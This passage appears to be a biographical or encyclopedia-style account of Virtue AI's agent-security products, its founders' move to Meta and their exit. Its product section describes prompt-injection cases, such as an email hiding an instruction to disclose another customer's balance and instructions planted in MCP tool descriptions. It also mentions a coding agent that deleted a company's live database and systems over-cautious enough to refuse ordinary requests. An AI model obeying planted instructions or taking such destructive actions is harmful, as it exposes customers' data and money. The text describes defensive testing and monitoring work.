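Before releasing the agent, the bank needs to find out how it can go wrong. VirtueRed does this by automated red teaming, running attacks that human testers would otherwise have to devise. One test might be an email containing a hidden instruction to send the writer somebody else's balance. This is a prompt injection, text planted so that a model will process it as an instruction. As SiliconANGLE's *Virtue AI raises $30M in funding for its AI safety tools* (2025) explains, the software also looks for leaked data, security flaws in code the model writes, and answers that break regulations such as the EU's AI Act. It also checks whether the system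 is so cautious that it refuses ordinary requests. The customer gets a report with a count of each type of problem and recommended fixes. The approach resembles DecodingTrust, which also combined ordinary and hostile tests, but VirtueRed applies it to the customer's own system.

An agent is harder to test than a chatbot because the tester has to see what it does. AgentSuite, which Virtue AI launched in January 2026, runs agents in sandboxes, closed copies of the places where they would work, such as a web browser or a command line. SiliconANGLE's *Virtue AI debuts AgentSuite platform to help enterprises secure AI agents* (2026) reports more than 50 of these sandboxes, while Help Net Security's *Virtue AI AgentSuite enables enterprises to test and secure AI agents* reports more than 30, and over 100 attack strategies. Developers can connect the tests to the system that releases their software,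 so they learn of a weakness before an update goes out. A later product, Agent ForgingGround, lets them rerun the same sequence of actions, so they can check whether a repair worked.

Testing cannot cover everything customers will type, so the second stage is a guardrail, VirtueGuard, that runs while people use the system. It checks text, images, audio, video and code, and blocks harmful output. If the bank's agent wrote a reply that included another customer's balance, VirtueGuard should block it.

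The third stage covers what the agent does. Agents often reach outside programs through servers that follow a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Each server gives the agent a description of its tool, and an attacker can hide instructions in that description, for instance to disclose training data. AgentSuite scans the descriptions for such instructions and the server's code for known flaws. Its gateway sits between the agent and the tools and blocks any request that breaks the company's rules. The bank could let the agent read an account but never transfer money from it.

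A separate component, ActionGuard, follows the whole sequence of actions. This matters because steps that are reasonable individually can be harmful together. For example, reading a customer file and sending an email may each be fine, but an agent that does one after the other could leak the file. Help Net Security describes ActionGuard as alerting users to unsafe actions, which is weaker than blocking them because an alert may come too late if the agent has already transferred money.

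The last stage is the audit record. AgentSuite logs an agent's conversations, actions and tool calls in one place, so that the bank can investigate an incident or show a regulator that it followed the rules. But a company can only audit the agents it knows about. On June 23, 2026, Virtue AI launched Shadow AI, software that finds agents that employees are running without approval. SiliconANGLE's *Virtue AI pulls the rug out* (2026) explains that Shadow AI records each agent's actions and the user and machine behind them, and lets the security team take a misbehaving agent offline.

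### Performance claims and customers

The performance figures come from Virtue AI itself, which claimed in April 2025 that its guardrail models were more than 30 times faster than alternatives and performed 40–50% better. SiliconANGLE reported the speed claim more narrowly, as a comparison between the text guardrail and Llama Guard 3, a free model from Meta. Virtue AI did not name the measure behind the 40–50% figure in its release. The measure matters because a guardrail could catch every attack by blocking everything, which would make it useless.

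In 2026 the company also claimed that its guardrails took less than 10 milliseconds on average and that it had grown 600% in a year. It did not say what had grown or from what starting point, and a young company can grow sixfold or sevenfold and still have little revenue.

The named customers are better evidence that the products were useful. Kai Wang, a product manager at Uber, said in the funding release that Uber was working with Virtue AI on guardrails for its generative AI applications. Arvind Jain, chief executive of the AI company Glean, also endorsed Virtue AI, although Lightspeed had invested in both companies. By January 2026 Virtue AI said its users included Nvidia, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and it added Anthropic, Zoom, Salesforce and ServiceNow in a later release.

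Gold (2026) likewise reported in Semafor's *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* that Virtue AI had worked with Anthropic, OpenAI and the US standards agency NIST. These relationships may have differed a good deal. Running a safety evaluation for an AI lab is a smaller commitment for both sides than supplying software that checks every answer a product gives.

### The move to Meta

Two days after the Shadow AI launch, on June 25, 2026, Axios reported in *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* that Li was leaving to join Meta Superintelligence Labs, Meta's division for advanced AI, along with Song, Koyejo and other members of the team. Axios cited an internal post. Li and Song would report to Nat Friedman, an executive in the division, and Koyejo to Rob Fergus, who ran FAIR, Meta's fundamental research lab. Axios did not name Guestrin among the founders joining Meta.

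In its post, Meta said the reason was its plans for AI products and agents used by billions of people, for which "keeping those systems safe, reliable, and trustworthy is foundational". Four days later, *'The goal is not to replace humans'* (Hale, 2026) identified Song as Meta's new vice president of AI research. Axios gave no title for Li.

On July 14, the Chinese technology site Leiphone published an account closer to Li's side, *独家解读丨为什么是 Virtue AI？* ("Why Virtue AI?"). It reported that Meta was already a customer. The two companies had begun with a partnership, and Meta had used the products for some time before it became interested in the people who made them. According to Leiphone, Meta's work on personalized agents, which would learn a user's preferences and carry out tasks for them, persuaded Li and her colleagues to consider the move. Other companies had also shown interest, though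 Leiphone does not name them.

According to Leiphone, Li's team wanted to keep their research independence and stay together. They also worried about their existing customers and about whether they would influence Meta's main systems or end up on the margins. They eventually judged that Meta's products and safety needs best matched their experience. The Leiphone article is sympathetic and appeared less than three weeks after the move. It is useful evidence of what Li hoped for, but much weaker evidence of Meta's intentions or of how serious the other companies were.

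Leiphone's headline calls the deal an acquisition, but the article likens it to the "team acquisitions" common in Silicon Valley. Axios also described it as hiring a team, not a whole company. In an ordinary acquisition, the buyer takes over the company's shares, and with them its products, contracts and debts. In a team hire, people change employers, but the company they leave still belongs to its shareholders and still has to serve its customers. Meta had done something similar in March, when it hired the founders and team of Dreamer, a startup that helped people build agents.

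Later events at Virtue AI are consistent with a team hire. In *Virtue AI announces leadership transition*, an undated notice online by August, the company said that Li and Koyejo were leaving and that Sohaib Shaikh was the new chief executive. Shaikh had joined as head of sales only in April, after more than eight years at the software company C3 AI. Daniel Le stayed on as chief financial and operating officer. The notice doesn't mention Meta or say whether Song kept her board seat or Guestrin stayed as chief scientist. Lightspeed's page still describes Virtue AI as a private company, but it also still lists Li as chief executive, so it is at least partly out of date.

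Meta and Virtue AI did not disclose the terms. In some team hires, the larger company also pays to license the startup's technology, which gives investors some return. It is unknown whether Virtue AI's investors received any such return.

### Li's views on agent security

Leiphone's article is also the fullest account of how Li saw the problem she was going to Meta to work on. It mostly paraphrases her and mixes her opinions with its own commentary, so its exact wording can't be reliably attributed to her.

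She starts from the premise that an agent can act on its own mistakes. When a chatbot produces a bad summary or faulty code, a person still has a chance to notice the mistake before acting on it. Leiphone gives the example of a coding agent that deleted a company's live database. Prompt injection is also more dangerous with agents, because an instruction planted in a web page or an email can lead to a real action, where it would once have produced only a strange reply.

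Li thinks the biggest challenge is that models are improving quickly while safety infrastructure, governance and industry standards lag behind. The article compares an agent to a "digital employee". A company decides what a new employee may see and do, supervises the work, and cancels the person's access when they leave. It needs to do the same for agents, but Li thinks many companies have not built the systems for this. She made a similar point as chief executive when she launched AgentSuite, saying that companies were already adopting agents and the question was "whether you have visibility and control over what those agents can actually do".

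This diagnosis also promoted Virtue AI, which sold the missing infrastructure. That commercial interest is a reason to look for other evidence, but Li's concern with systems that fail under attack goes back to her thesis, long before she had a product to sell.

She also thinks alignment and security are hard to separate once agents are involved. Alignment concerns whether an AI system's goals and behavior match what people intend, and security concerns whether it withstands attack and misuse. If the bank's agent sends a customer's file to a stranger, it may have obeyed an instruction hidden in an email, which is a security failure, or pursued its task in a way nobody wanted, which is an alignment failure. Either way, the customer suffers the same loss, and strict limits on what the agent can send would help.

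The distinction still matters for choosing a fix. Filtering out malicious emails won't correct a bad habit an agent learned in training, and retraining the agent may not stop the next attacker. Li's argument is strongest as a case for shared controls, such as permissions and monitoring, that limit the damage whatever the cause. It is less convincing if it means the two problems are now the same.

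Leiphone concludes that safety work can't wait until just before launch. It recommends that a company's own red team work alongside developers throughout, with outsiders brought in at important releases to catch what the insiders miss. It also argues that governance has to go beyond principles to procedures that can be measured and audited. At Meta, Li would have had an unusually large set of products on which to try these ideas.

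### The departure from Meta

On October 2, 2026, Gold reported that Meta was letting go of the employees it had hired from Virtue AI. "Unfortunately, the arrangement didn't work out as planned," Meta's spokesperson Andy Stone told Semafor. Stone attributed the break to clashing work styles and said that Meta Superintelligence Labs remained focused on AI safety, alignment and the risks of the most advanced systems. Gold wrote that the hires had joined four months earlier, in June, but Axios had reported the move only 99 days before.

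Stone's statement is about the hires as a group. The next day, the Korean news site iNews24 published 전 (2026), *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고* ("Meta dismisses AI safety experts three months after hiring them"), which named Li, Song and Koyejo as the co-founders who had joined in June but didn't state that Li in particular was leaving. She very probably was, since she was the startup's former chief executive and Meta announced no exception for her. However, Meta could have kept somebody on without announcing it, and the reports don't give anyone's last working day.

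The explanation also lacks detail. "Clashing work styles" could mean a disagreement over research independence, the speed of product releases, or who reported to whom. Li's team had worries close to some of these before the move, according to Leiphone, but there is no evidence yet that any of them was the cause. It is also unclear how far the decision was mutual. The Korean headline uses "dismisses", Semafor's uses "parts ways", and Meta's own word, "arrangement", fits either.

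Both reports discussed the departures alongside a wider argument about AI regulation. Gold took them as a sign that Meta was still working out its approach to AI safety, while 전 noted that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, thought developers should decide for themselves how fast to go. Losing one team after three months is weak evidence that Meta had lost interest in safety, and a spokesperson's assurance to the contrary does little to settle the question.

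Only Meta's side has emerged so far, with no public reply found from Li, Song or Koyejo. Their silence doesn't mean they accept Meta's account, since people who leave large companies often sign agreements that limit what they can say.

Li's current position in industry is therefore uncertain. As of early December 2026, there is no sign that she has started a new company, taken a job at another one or returned to Virtue AI, where Shaikh had already taken over as chief executive before Li left Meta. The company's notice about Shaikh describes a business continuing with the same products and lead investors, but it predates the October news. There are no reports of customers leaving after the founders did, or of what Meta, a former customer, now uses in place of the team it hired.
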